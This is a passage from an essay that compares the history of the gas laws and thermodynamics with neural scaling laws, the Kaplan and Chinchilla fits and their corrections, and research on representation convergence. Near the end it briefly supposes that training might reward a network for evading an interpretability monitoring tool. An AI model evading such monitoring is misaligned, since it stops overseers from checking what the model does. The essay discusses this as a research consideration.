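The gas laws were empirical regularities that still needed a theory, but the second law of thermodynamics was already a theory, because physicists could derive results such as Carnot's limit from it. Einstein (1919), in *What Is The Theory Of Relativity?*, distinguished two kinds of theory. A *constructive theory* builds complicated phenomena out of simple parts, as the kinetic theory of gases does with moving molecules. A *principle theory* starts from a general fact of experience and works out conditions that every process must meet. His example was thermodynamics, which starts from the fact that perpetual motion is impossible. He thought that constructive theories were more complete and adaptable, while principle theories had more secure foundations.

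According to Brush's *History of the Kinetic Theory of Gases* (2004), Clausius had been thinking about molecular motion before he published his first paper on thermodynamics, in 1850. He held those ideas back until 1857 because he did not want the laws of heat to seem to depend on a guess about molecules.

So thermodynamics is a weaker precedent for relying on an unexplained pattern than LeCun suggested. Engineers who trusted Carnot's bound were relying on a theory, even though that theory did not describe molecules.

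Convergence research looks more like work on gases in 1802. Gay-Lussac had found that very different substances behaved alike, but he could not explain why. He did have a number that others could check, and forty years later Regnault remeasured it for air and got a value about 2 per cent lower. Convergence researchers have no such number yet. Einstein said in *Principles of Theoretical Physics* (1914), an address to the Prussian Academy of Sciences, that a theorist can do nothing with isolated empirical laws until someone finds principles from which to reason.

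Most of the theory that Simon and colleagues expect for deep learning would be constructive, because it would start from weights and training steps. A principle theory of convergence might instead start from something researchers had tried hard to do and never managed, such as training a very capable network whose representations resembled no other network's. It might then derive a minimum similarity for any network of a given ability, including networks nobody had built. It would not need to explain how training produces the similarity. Convergence has no accepted principle of this kind, and there have been far fewer failed attempts to break it than to build a perpetual motion machine.

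### How molecules explain the gas laws

The molecular explanation of PV = NkT starts with one molecule of mass m bouncing around inside a cubic box with sides of length L. Let v be the part of its velocity that points towards the right-hand wall. Each time the molecule bounces off that wall, its momentum changes by 2mv. It hits the wall again after travelling to the opposite wall and back, which takes 2L/v. Its average force on the wall is therefore 2mv divided by 2L/v, or mv²/L.

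The pressure is the total force from N molecules divided by the wall's area, L². This gives PV = N × (average of mv²). The molecules move equally in all three directions, so the average of mv² is two thirds of their average kinetic energy, E:

PV = (2/3)NE

This matches the gas law if E = (3/2)kT. Temperature, at least in a gas, is a measure of how energetically the molecules move.

The derivation also shows when the law should fail, because it treats the molecules as points that exert no force on each other between collisions. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals corrected both assumptions, writing for a fixed amount of gas

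(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

Here b allows for the space the molecules take up, a allows for their attraction to each other, and R is Nk for that amount of gas. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the equation gives a pressure about 0.4 per cent below the simple law's value, and at ten times the density about 4 per cent below. Regnault had measured such deviations, and physicists now knew what caused them. They still had to get a and b from measurements on each gas, but the equation also gave a good qualitative account of how a gas turns into a liquid, which the gas laws did not cover.

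Deriving a law does not show that the assumptions behind the derivation are true. Newton had already derived Boyle's law by assuming that particles of air repel their neighbours with a force inversely proportional to distance. Daniel Bernoulli published a derivation based on moving particles in 1738, but most scientists preferred Newton's picture for more than a century, partly because it fitted well with the caloric theory. That theory had real successes, including Pierre-Simon Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound. John James Waterston sent the Royal Society a detailed kinetic theory in 1845, but its referees rejected it, and it stayed in the archives until 1891. Researchers looking for a theory of convergence could likewise find several explanations that all reproduce the pattern, with no easy way to tell which is right.

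The two pictures of gases differed in how well they could be applied to new questions. Clausius calculated in 1857 that oxygen molecules travel at about 461 metres per second at the freezing point of water. The Dutch meteorologist C.H.D. Buys-Ballot objected that at that speed the smell of ammonia would cross a room almost at once, but it takes a minute or so. Clausius replied that molecules are large enough to collide often, so each one keeps changing direction and makes slow progress. This could easily have been an excuse to save the theory, but James Clerk Maxwell then used the average distance between collisions to calculate a gas's viscosity, its resistance to flow, and got a result he did not believe.

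Viscosity in a gas comes from molecules that carry momentum between faster and slower layers. A denser gas has more molecules to carry the momentum, but each travels a shorter distance before it collides. The two effects cancel, so Maxwell predicted that the viscosity of a gas would not depend on its density. The only measurements available seemed to show that it did, and he expected the prediction to refute the kinetic theory. He then did the experiment himself and found that the viscosity of air was constant over a wide range of densities. The earlier analysis had given the wrong result because it assumed that viscosity falls smoothly to zero as a gas thins out. Brush adds that the prediction fails in a very thin gas, where the molecules mostly hit the walls, and in a very dense one, where three or more collide at once.

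### The heat capacities of diatomic gases

The same theory made a plainly wrong prediction about heat. Heating a gas by one degree takes more heat at constant pressure than at constant volume, because at constant pressure the gas expands and some of the energy goes into pushing back its surroundings. Physicists write γ for the ratio of the first amount of heat to the second.

According to Maxwell's *equipartition theorem*, each independent way in which a molecule can move holds the same average energy, (1/2)kT. If there are n such ways, heating the gas by one degree at constant volume takes (n/2)k per molecule, and doing so at constant pressure takes k more. So

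γ = (n + 2)/n

A single atom can move in three directions, so n is 3. A rigid molecule of any ordinary shape can also rotate about three axes, so n is 6. A molecule with two atoms can also vibrate along the line between them, and the vibration counts twice because a stretched bond stores energy too.

| Model of the molecule | n | Predicted γ | Measured at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single point | 3 | 1.667 | 1.67 (mercury vapour) |
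| Rigid body that rotates about three axes | 6 | 1.333 | 1.408 (air) |
| Two atoms, rotating about two axes | 5 | 1.400 | 1.408 (air) |
| Two atoms, rotating about two axes and vibrating | 7 | 1.286 | 1.408 (air) |

Boltzmann chose the third model in 1877. He argued that collisions could not set a molecule spinning about the line between its two atoms, and that vibrations were too brief to count. The model's prediction was almost exactly right. Maxwell still rejected the model, and by the mechanics of the time he had the better argument. He pointed out that any body with some width can spin about all three axes, and that the light from hot gases showed molecules vibrating.

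Physicists openly acknowledged the problem, and *On Feynman's Discussion of Classical Physics Failing at Specific Heat* (Stacey, 2021) collects their comments. Maxwell called it the greatest difficulty yet for the molecular theory. Willard Gibbs, who gave statistical mechanics its general form, wrote in 1901 that anyone who relied on hypotheses about the make-up of matter was "building on an insecure foundation". James Jeans wrote in 1904 that the theory's result was "in flagrant opposition to experiment".

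Quantum mechanics solved the problem by showing that a molecule can gain rotational or vibrational energy only in steps. For nitrogen at room temperature, one step of vibration takes about 11 times kT. Collisions rarely supply that much, so fewer than one molecule in 50,000 is vibrating at any moment. The step for spinning about the line between the atoms is far larger. Boltzmann's model therefore had the right n for a reason he could not have known. In a very hot gas, the molecules begin to vibrate and γ falls below 1.4.

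This failure did not affect thermodynamics. Clausius had derived the difference between the two heat capacities of an ideal gas without assuming anything about its molecules, and his result holds for every model in the table. Thermodynamics takes the value of γ from experiment, so only the molecular theory, which predicted γ, could get it wrong.

### Fluctuations and the error in the second law

The molecular account's biggest change was to make the second law a statement about probabilities. Suppose N molecules move freely about a box, each equally likely to be in either half. On average the left half holds N/2 molecules, with a standard deviation (a typical departure from the average) of √N/2. The relative fluctuation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, is therefore 1/√N.

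With 100 molecules in a container, the left half typically holds 50, give or take 5, a fluctuation of 10 per cent. With 10²² molecules, roughly the number in a third of a litre of air, the fluctuation is about one part in a hundred billion, too small for any ordinary pressure gauge to detect. Two or three numbers are enough to describe such a gas for most purposes, so it is a favourite example among supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

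Boltzmann used the same kind of counting to explain entropy. There is one way to put all 100 molecules in the left half, but there are about 10²⁹ ways to put 50 in each half. If every arrangement is equally likely, the gas will almost always be close to evenly spread. Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements that look the same from outside, so entropy rises as the gas spreads out. Mechanics allows the gas to gather in the left half again, but the chance of finding it there at a given moment is about 1 in 10³⁰ for 100 molecules. For 10²² molecules, it is 1 in a number with about 3 × 10²¹ digits.

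The second law has exceptions, and statistical mechanics gives their size. The mathematician John Baez's *The Space of Physical Frameworks (Part 2)* and its sequels (2024) describe thermodynamics without molecules, then recover it from statistical mechanics by letting Boltzmann's constant, k, shrink to zero. This limit makes sense because k sets the size of the fluctuations, which classical thermodynamics leaves out.

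People had in fact been watching fluctuations since 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny grains jiggling endlessly in water. In 1905 Einstein worked out how far such a grain should wander if molecules were hitting it at random. Along any one direction, the average squared distance after time t is

2kTt/(6πηa)

where a is the grain's radius and η is the viscosity of the liquid. For a grain one micrometre across in water at room temperature, this comes to a typical distance of about 7 micrometres in a minute, and only twice as far in four minutes. Jean Perrin's measurements in Paris from 1908 agreed with the formula. He could also turn it round to find k, and from k the number of molecules in a standard amount of gas. He got about 7 × 10²³, against the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³. Ernst Mach and Wilhelm Ostwald had argued for years that there was no convincing evidence for atoms. Ostwald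 changed his mind after these experiments.

Physicists have since measured brief reversals of the second law. In 2002 a group at the Australian National University used a laser to drag a microscopic bead through water. Usually the dragging warmed the water, but in some runs lasting up to a second or two, the bead took heat from the water and turned it into work. The *fluctuation theorem*, from the 1990s, describes how rare such runs should be. A run that lowers entropy by an amount A, in units of k, is eᴬ times less likely than one that raises it by A. This factor is about 2.7 for A = 1 and about 22,000 for A = 10. A steam engine raises entropy by something like 10²⁴ units every second, so a reversal is too unlikely for anyone to see.

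### Maxwell's demon

If the second law holds only because exceptions are rare, someone might be able to seek out the exceptions. Maxwell raised this possibility in an 1867 letter to Peter Guthrie Tait. He imagined a tiny being, later called Maxwell's demon, who guards a frictionless door between a hot gas and a cold one. Some molecules in the cold gas move faster than is typical of the hot gas, and some in the hot gas are unusually slow. The demon opens the door only to let fast molecules into the hot side and slow ones into the cold side, so the hot gas gets hotter and the cold gas colder, apparently without any work. Maxwell concluded that the second law is statistical and holds only because we can't sort molecules this way.

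Maxwell's demon tests whether the second law is reliable against an adversary. The law is reliable under chance because chance almost never produces exceptions, but the demon deliberately picks them out one at a time.

The simplest demons fail for mechanical reasons. Marian Smoluchowski pointed out in 1912 that a trapdoor light enough for a single molecule to push open would soon jiggle at random and let molecules through both ways. An intelligent demon is harder to rule out. In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a box containing one molecule. The demon slides in a partition, checks which half the molecule is in, and lets the molecule push the partition outwards like a piston. This extracts kT ln 2 of work from the surrounding heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and the demon can repeat the process forever.

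Most physicists now accept a reply that comes from Rolf Landauer of IBM, who argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. His colleague Charles Bennett applied this to the demon in 1982. The demon has to remember which half the molecule was in, and eventually it must clear its memory to make room for the next observation. Clearing each bit takes at least as much work as the demon gained by using it. In 2012 a group in Lyon erased a one-bit memory, made from a single bead in a laser trap, and found that the heat released approached Landauer's minimum as they erased it more slowly.

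John Earman and John Norton argued in 1999 that this reply is either circular or unsupported. If the demon is assumed to obey the second law, it cannot break the law, and talk of information adds nothing. Without that assumption, Landauer has no grounds for claiming that erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat. They seem right that Landauer's principle is not an independent proof that the demon must fail. Their criticism does less to weaken the broader conclusion that such demons fail, because nobody has described in full physical detail one that violates the second law once its memory and power supply are included.

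An optimisation process that searches for inputs on which two networks disagree works rather like Maxwell's demon. If the networks disagree on only one input in a billion, the disagreement matters a great deal when someone picks the inputs, though little when they arrive by chance. On Landauer's account, the demon's search must use a known minimum amount of energy. No one has derived a comparable minimum for the search for disagreements between networks, and it could be very low.

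### How far thermodynamics reduces to mechanics

Statistical mechanics leaves several things about thermodynamics unexplained, although textbooks often present it as a complete explanation. The oldest of these problems is the direction of time. In 1872 Boltzmann seemed to have proved from mechanics that a gas always moves towards equilibrium, the evenly mixed state. His colleague Josef Loschmidt objected in 1876 that Newton's laws work equally well in reverse. If someone reversed the velocity of every molecule in a gas that had just spread out, the gas would contract again. In the 1890s Ernst Zermelo raised another objection, based on Henri Poincaré's theorem that an isolated gas in a box will eventually return arbitrarily close to any state it has been in.

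Boltzmann replied to Zermelo that the waiting time is far too long for anyone to see this happen. He argued against Loschmidt that only a tiny fraction of arrangements would lead a gas to gather together. In the 1890s he also conceded that his proof needed an extra assumption, which the British scientist S.H. Burbury had identified. The assumption is that molecules about to collide have unrelated velocities, and Boltzmann admitted that this might be false in a dense gas.

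The counting argument also gives the wrong answer about the past. When a half-melted ice cube sits in a glass of warm water, nearly all the possible arrangements of the molecules lead to a more melted cube a minute later, as expected. But because the laws of mechanics work in both directions in time, nearly all of those arrangements also imply that the cube was more melted a minute earlier. To avoid this, physicists and philosophers usually assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. This assumption does not come from the mechanics of molecules, and there is no agreed explanation of why the universe began that way.

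Another difficulty is *coarse-graining*, the grouping of many molecular arrangements into one state because they look alike to an observer. Entropy depends on this grouping. Brush compares the grouping to bridge, where a perfect deal is exactly as likely as any other particular deal and seems special only because the rules group the other deals together as ordinary. An observer who could track every molecule would not see entropy rise in the same way. People who measure temperature and pressure will all group the arrangements in much the same way, so entropy is not a matter of opinion. But the second law, in its statistical form, is partly about which quantities an observer can measure and control.

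The probabilities need an assumption too. *Equipartition of energy, Avogadro law and ratio of specific heats* points out that no one has derived them from mechanics alone, and that physicists postulate them instead.

*Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (te Vrugt, Needham and Schmitz, 2022) goes further and argues that thermodynamics does not reduce to statistical mechanics. One reason it gives is that temperature is average molecular energy only in some systems, such as gases. Light and sets of atomic magnets also have temperatures, though neither is a collection of flying molecules. Many philosophers of physics disagree, and a defender of reduction could reply that statistical mechanics has a more general definition of temperature (how fast energy rises with entropy) that covers all these cases.

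Physicists know almost nothing about the microscopic structure of black holes, but they can still apply thermodynamics to them because the second law doesn't depend on what an engine is made of. Einstein thought that classical thermodynamics would never be overthrown, but only "within the framework of the applicability of its basic concepts". A bead in a laser trap, or a box with one molecule in it, is outside that framework.

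## How well have neural scaling laws served without an agreed explanation?

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, compared their formulas for how language models improve with size to the ideal gas law, which also holds regardless of most microscopic details. They hoped that someone would find "a 'statistical mechanics' underlying the 'thermodynamics' we have observed". AI companies used the formulas to plan very expensive training runs without waiting for such a theory, and in 2022 a second group found that the resulting models were far too large for their computing budgets.

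### The first formulas

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 is about as good as guessing among seven equally likely tokens, since e² is about 7.4.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights). When there was plenty of training text, the loss followed

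L = (K/N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and K is a constant. This is a power law: multiplying N by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5 per cent, whether the model is small or large. Similar formulas held for the amount of text and of computation. The network's shape hardly mattered, and a model with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

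Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of these laws. They knew that the laws must fail somewhere, because a pure power law falls towards zero and no model can predict text perfectly. They also found that two of their formulas contradicted each other beyond roughly 9 × 10²³ arithmetic operations of training, where one predicted a lower loss than the other allowed for the amount of text. They thought this point was many orders of magnitude away, but by 2021 DeepMind had used about two thirds of that much computation to train its Gopher model.

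### A worked prediction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

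Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, N^α is about 4,870 and D^β is about 2,520, so the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 406.4/4,870 + 410.7/2,520, or 1.94.

| Model | E | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
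| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla is smaller than Gopher, which raises its loss a little, but it was trained on more text, which lowers its loss by more. Chinchilla was much more capable despite the seemingly small difference in loss. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent.

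The formula also gives the best size for a budget. Training takes about 6ND operations, so at a fixed budget a model that is 1 per cent larger must train on about 1 per cent less text. The second term then shrinks by α per cent and the third grows by β per cent. The loss is lowest where these changes cancel, which is where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. Replacing D with C/6N, where C is the budget, gives

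N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that the fitted values of α and β are nearly equal. The exponent is therefore close to one half, and the best number of tokens per parameter barely changes with the compute budget.

### Why the two groups gave different advice

Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that the best model size grows as computation raised to the power 0.73. With ten times the computation, they advised making the model about 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5 and recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. The difference grows with the size of the extrapolation. For a thousandfold increase in computation, the first exponent gives a model 155 times larger, and the second gives one 32 times larger.

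Companies had mostly followed the first advice. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, Gopher on 1.1, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on 0.5, while Chinchilla was trained on 20.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference partly on the learning rate, or step size. Developers usually lower it over the course of training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run. This was a reasonable guess, but it turned out to explain little. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older method and then corrected it one step at a time, using over 900 training runs. Their results on one dataset were as follows (R² measures how closely the points follow the fitted line, and 1 is perfect):

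| Analysis | Exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Also counting the last layer's computation | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Also lowering the learning rate to suit each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tuning other settings for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 0.997 |

(The first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's headline figure included a correction for batch size, the amount of text in each training step. Without it, they had found 0.88.)

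The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token. Leaving it out of the count understated the computation by about 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest. The warm-up, an opening period in which the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens. That was longer than the best total training length for some small models, so they seemed to need more text than they did.

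Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. These are a negligible share of a large model but about half of one with 20 million parameters. Pearce and Song took Hoffmann's formula, removed the embedding parameters and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan used. A power law fitted to the results had an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, although the formula implies about 0.5 for large models. The two explanations overlap, but Porian and colleagues give more weight to how the small models were trained.

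Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings because this made the trends much cleaner. But in Porian's table, the most biased analysis had the highest R², so checking how well the line fitted would not have revealed the error. A clean trend in similarity scores would likewise be weak evidence of convergence.

### The 2024 correction

Hoffmann's own fit was also wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best model size in three ways, and only the third used the formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and refitted the formula:

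| | E | A | B | α | β | Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | about 70 |
| Refitted in 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.35 | 0.37 | about 20 |

The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made them look small enough to stop. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the published fit less accurate. Its narrow range for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was already a warning sign, since Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

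The practical advice still held, because the other two methods had not used the faulty fit and had already given about 20 tokens per parameter. But the correction matters for extrapolation. For Chinchilla, the refitted formula gives a loss of 1.97, within 2 per cent of the original prediction. The two versions differ much more on how far the loss could still fall with unlimited parameters and text. The original gives 0.25 and the refitted version gives 0.16, so about a third of the predicted further improvement was an artefact of the fit.

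The refitted constants also give a rough idea of how much computation the 2020 advice wasted. By my calculation, a model with about 46 billion parameters, trained on 900 billion tokens, would have matched Gopher's loss with half the training computation. At about a sixth of Gopher's size, it would also have needed much less computation to run. Pearce and Song write of "vast amounts of compute" used inefficiently across the field.

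Even the corrected ratio holds only under certain conditions. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for much longer, because it costs less to run. The ratio also depends on the kind of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually removing noise, need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as Chinchilla's rule prescribes.

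### Formulas that fit better

The Chinchilla formula is most useful for predicting the loss of models larger than those used to fit it, but its predictions are least accurate there. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that they got worse as the gap in computation between the fitted and predicted models grew. *Skaling* (2026) found that, on one large collection of training runs, the formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The paper's revised formula cut the error roughly in half inside the range, but by only about 6 per cent far outside it. Its advantage was much larger when both formulas were fitted to fewer runs.

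*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve on earlier formulas with one that joins several power laws with smooth bends. It can include the learning rate and repeated training text as well as model size and the amount of data. The paper compares this formula with the Chinchilla formula and other alternatives on runs not used for fitting. The new formula extrapolated best on 61 per cent of the image tasks and 89 per cent of the language tasks. On Hoffmann's training data, its typical error was about 0.4 per cent, against 1.7 per cent for the Chinchilla formula.

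The formula from Caballero and colleagues is a real improvement for forecasters, but it explains very little. They prove that with enough bends it can approximate any continuous positive curve, so no smooth pattern of results could refute it. They also found that it can't extrapolate past a bend unless some of the fitted data lies close to that bend. A forecaster with data only from well before a bend would have no warning of it. In contrast, astronomers could use Newton's theory to calculate the size of Jupiter's deviation from Kepler's third law without first fitting a curve to it.

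### Candidate explanations

The oldest detailed explanation derives the exponent α from the dimension of the data. In *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, Sharma and Kaplan (2022) assume that the inputs lie on a d-dimensional surface and that a network divides it into N small regions. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, so the width is proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a linear function within each region, its error there is proportional to the width squared. The loss scales as the square of the error, so it falls as N^(−4/d), which gives α ≈ 4/d.

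Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training small "student" networks to imitate "teacher" networks, which let them vary d, and the measured exponents supported the theory. They also tested it on simple image classifiers. For language models they could only put a lower bound on d, because measurements of large dimensions are unreliable. The theory's estimate of d also depends on how the exponent was fitted. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions for language, while Hoffmann's 0.34 implies about 12. These estimates differ mainly because Hoffmann's formula subtracts a floor and Kaplan's does not.

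In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed instead that networks learn many separate skills, starting with the most common. Suppose the kth most common skill is useful with a frequency proportional to k^(−1−a). A network that has learned the first n skills still lacks the rarer ones, whose total frequency is roughly proportional to n^(−a). If the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the loss follows a power law with exponent a. On this account, a network can learn each skill suddenly even though its average loss falls smoothly.

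*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have proved this explanation in several artificial settings, such as a collection of separate logic puzzles. It also cites experiments from 2026 in which power laws appeared without any obvious power law in the data. Skill frequencies may therefore be sufficient to cause power laws, but not necessary.

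Theories based on the spectrum of the data use the same arithmetic. Natural data varies a lot in a few directions and progressively less in the others, and in the simplest version a network learns the strongest directions first. If the strengths of the directions fall as a power law, so does the total strength of the directions the network has not yet learned. For kernel methods, a simpler kind of learning in which the features stay fixed, researchers can predict the loss curve from the spectrum. Cagnetta and colleagues consider this a limited guide to language models, which learn new features as they train.

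One explanation attributes the scaling law to feature superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. These features interfere with one another, but two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so wider networks have less interference. In 2025 Liu and colleagues showed that superposition can produce a power law even if the features' frequencies do not follow one. If the resulting loss falls as 1/m and developers increase width and depth together, N grows as m³ and α should be about one third, which is close to the fitted values of 0.34 and 0.35. However, this is a match to only one number, and Sharma and Kaplan's theory gives the same value if d is 12.

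The final candidate explanation is implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri, 2026) studies a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. The perceptron's weights keep growing as it trains. Its error relative to that of a simple baseline rule at first falls as the −1/2 power of the weights' size, and the size that gives the lowest relative error is proportional to the number of training examples. The lowest relative error therefore falls as the −1/2 power of the number of examples.

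D'Amico and colleagues found the same two-part pattern in three kinds of image classifier on three datasets, but they had to measure the exponents, which varied with the network and the training method. In the perceptron, the pattern disappeared when they trained with squared error instead of the usual classification loss. Sharma and Kaplan's theory also covers squared error, so implicit bias is probably not the only source of scaling laws.

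These explanations all predict a straight line on a logarithmic graph, so finding one doesn't show which are correct. Boyle's law was similarly consistent with both Newton's repelling particles and Bernoulli's moving ones. Several of the explanations could also be true at once, for different networks or different parts of the loss.

### Predicting an exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues went further than most, by predicting an exponent from measurements of real language. Their theory covers the case where the amount of training text is the only limit, and has three steps:

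1. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β). (This β is unrelated to Hoffmann's.) In a sample of P tokens, random noise is proportional to P^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect links only up to a distance n* where the two are equal, which makes n* proportional to P^(1/2β).
2. The next token becomes easier to predict with more context. The uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as n^(−γ).
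3. If the model quickly learns to use all the context within n*, its loss above the floor is proportional to (n*)^(−γ), or P^(−γ/2β).

The researchers measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, so the predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185. The predicted exponent for a set of Wikipedia articles is 0.141. Ten times as much text should therefore cut the loss above the floor by 35 per cent for the stories and 28 per cent for the articles. The learning curves of models trained from scratch agreed with both predictions within the margins of error over most of the range tested.

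Unlike a fitted curve, this theory specifies when it should fail: when n* approaches the longest context the model can read, and for shallow networks, which don't learn quickly enough within n*. But the tests reached an n* of only a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and can read contexts of 100,000 or more. The theory also does not predict how loss depends on model size. Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ with trained models, so it is not wholly independent of neural networks, although several architectures gave consistent values.

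As of 2026, researchers can predict one kind of exponent in small experiments, but they still have to measure the exponents for large models. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is unresolved why the loss follows a power law at all, and Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws among the open problems for the theory they hope for.

### What the laws leave out

A forecast of average loss doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do at particular tasks. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every type of text in a large test collection, and it scored 67 per cent on conceptual physics questions, compared with Gopher's 49. But it scored only 32 per cent on college mathematics, compared with Gopher's 37, and it also did worse in econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Forecasters can fit a separate curve to each ability, as Caballero and colleagues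 did for several tasks, but they then need data from near any bend in the curve.

The laws hold up better than one might expect on text that differs from the training data. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web pages, and the loss improved with model size in much the same way as on the training text. It was higher by a roughly constant amount, but that amount had to be measured. Since the test texts were all ordinary kinds of writing, the result is not evidence about text written to make a model fail.

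Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that toxicity in unprompted text, one of the few safety-relevant behaviours they measured, was largely independent of loss. They generated 25,000 passages from Chinchilla without a prompt and scored them with an automatic classifier. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity score was 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher. Both models had been through only the first stage of training, on general text. Companies now train chatbots further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and the formulas do not cover that stage.

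Rare behaviour is even harder to see in average loss. If a model's loss rose by 10 on one token in a million, its average loss would rise by 0.00001. The 2022 and 2024 versions of the Chinchilla formula predict losses for Chinchilla itself that differ by more than 3,000 times that amount.

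## What can a theory guarantee that a fitted pattern cannot?

The Chinchilla formula and Kepler's laws both began as patterns that people fitted to data, and both gave good forecasts before anyone could explain them. Someone who wants a theory of such a pattern may be hoping for any of five things:

- A domain of validity. The molecular derivation of the gas laws shows that they should fail in a dense gas.
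- The size of the error. Newton's formula shows that Kepler's third law makes Jupiter's year about two days too long.
- Predictions in new regimes, where nobody has taken measurements. Le Verrier used Newton's theory to work out where to look for Neptune.
- Predictions under intervention, when someone deliberately changes part of the system. In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps used economic theory to argue that a well-known link between inflation and unemployment would not survive a government's attempt to exploit it.
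- Worst-case bounds. Carnot's limit covers every heat engine, including those that nobody has invented.

Careful measurement can supply some of this without a theory, as Regnault's work on gases did, but only for conditions someone has tested.

A theory may also supply only some of these things. Thermodynamics limits the efficiency of every heat engine, but physicists still have to measure how much heat a gas absorbs. So we need to know which of them a theory of convergence would supply. A monitoring tool carried over to a newly trained network needs predictions that hold under intervention, because new training changes the system. If that training rewards evading the tool, it also needs something close to a worst-case bound.

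### Interventions

A barometer's reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both, so the reading is a good forecast. But if someone fixed the dial at a randomly chosen reading, storms would come and go as before, and the reading would no longer predict them.

The philosopher James Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, uses this example to define an *intervention*. Roughly, a change in X is an intervention with respect to Y if it can affect Y only through X and is not correlated with Y's other causes. A drug trial fails this test if doctors give the drug to the healthier patients. It also fails if patients know who received the drug, because hope might help them recover even if the drug does nothing.

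Woodward calls a generalisation *invariant* if it would still hold under at least some interventions on the quantities it relates. The gas law is invariant because heating a gas in a rigid container raises its pressure by the amount the law gives. Invariance comes in degrees, and the range of changes under which a generalisation holds is its *domain of invariance*.

Almost any true statement remains true under some changes. Woodward's example is "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes", which would have been true wherever Mars happened to be. It would have been false if someone had added a penny, because being in the pocket doesn't make a coin a dime. Convergence researchers who get the same similarity score after changing a network's random starting point have learned something, but perhaps only that the starting point, like the position of Mars, doesn't affect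 the result. A harder test would be to change the supposed cause of the convergence, such as the training data, and see whether the similarity changes as predicted.

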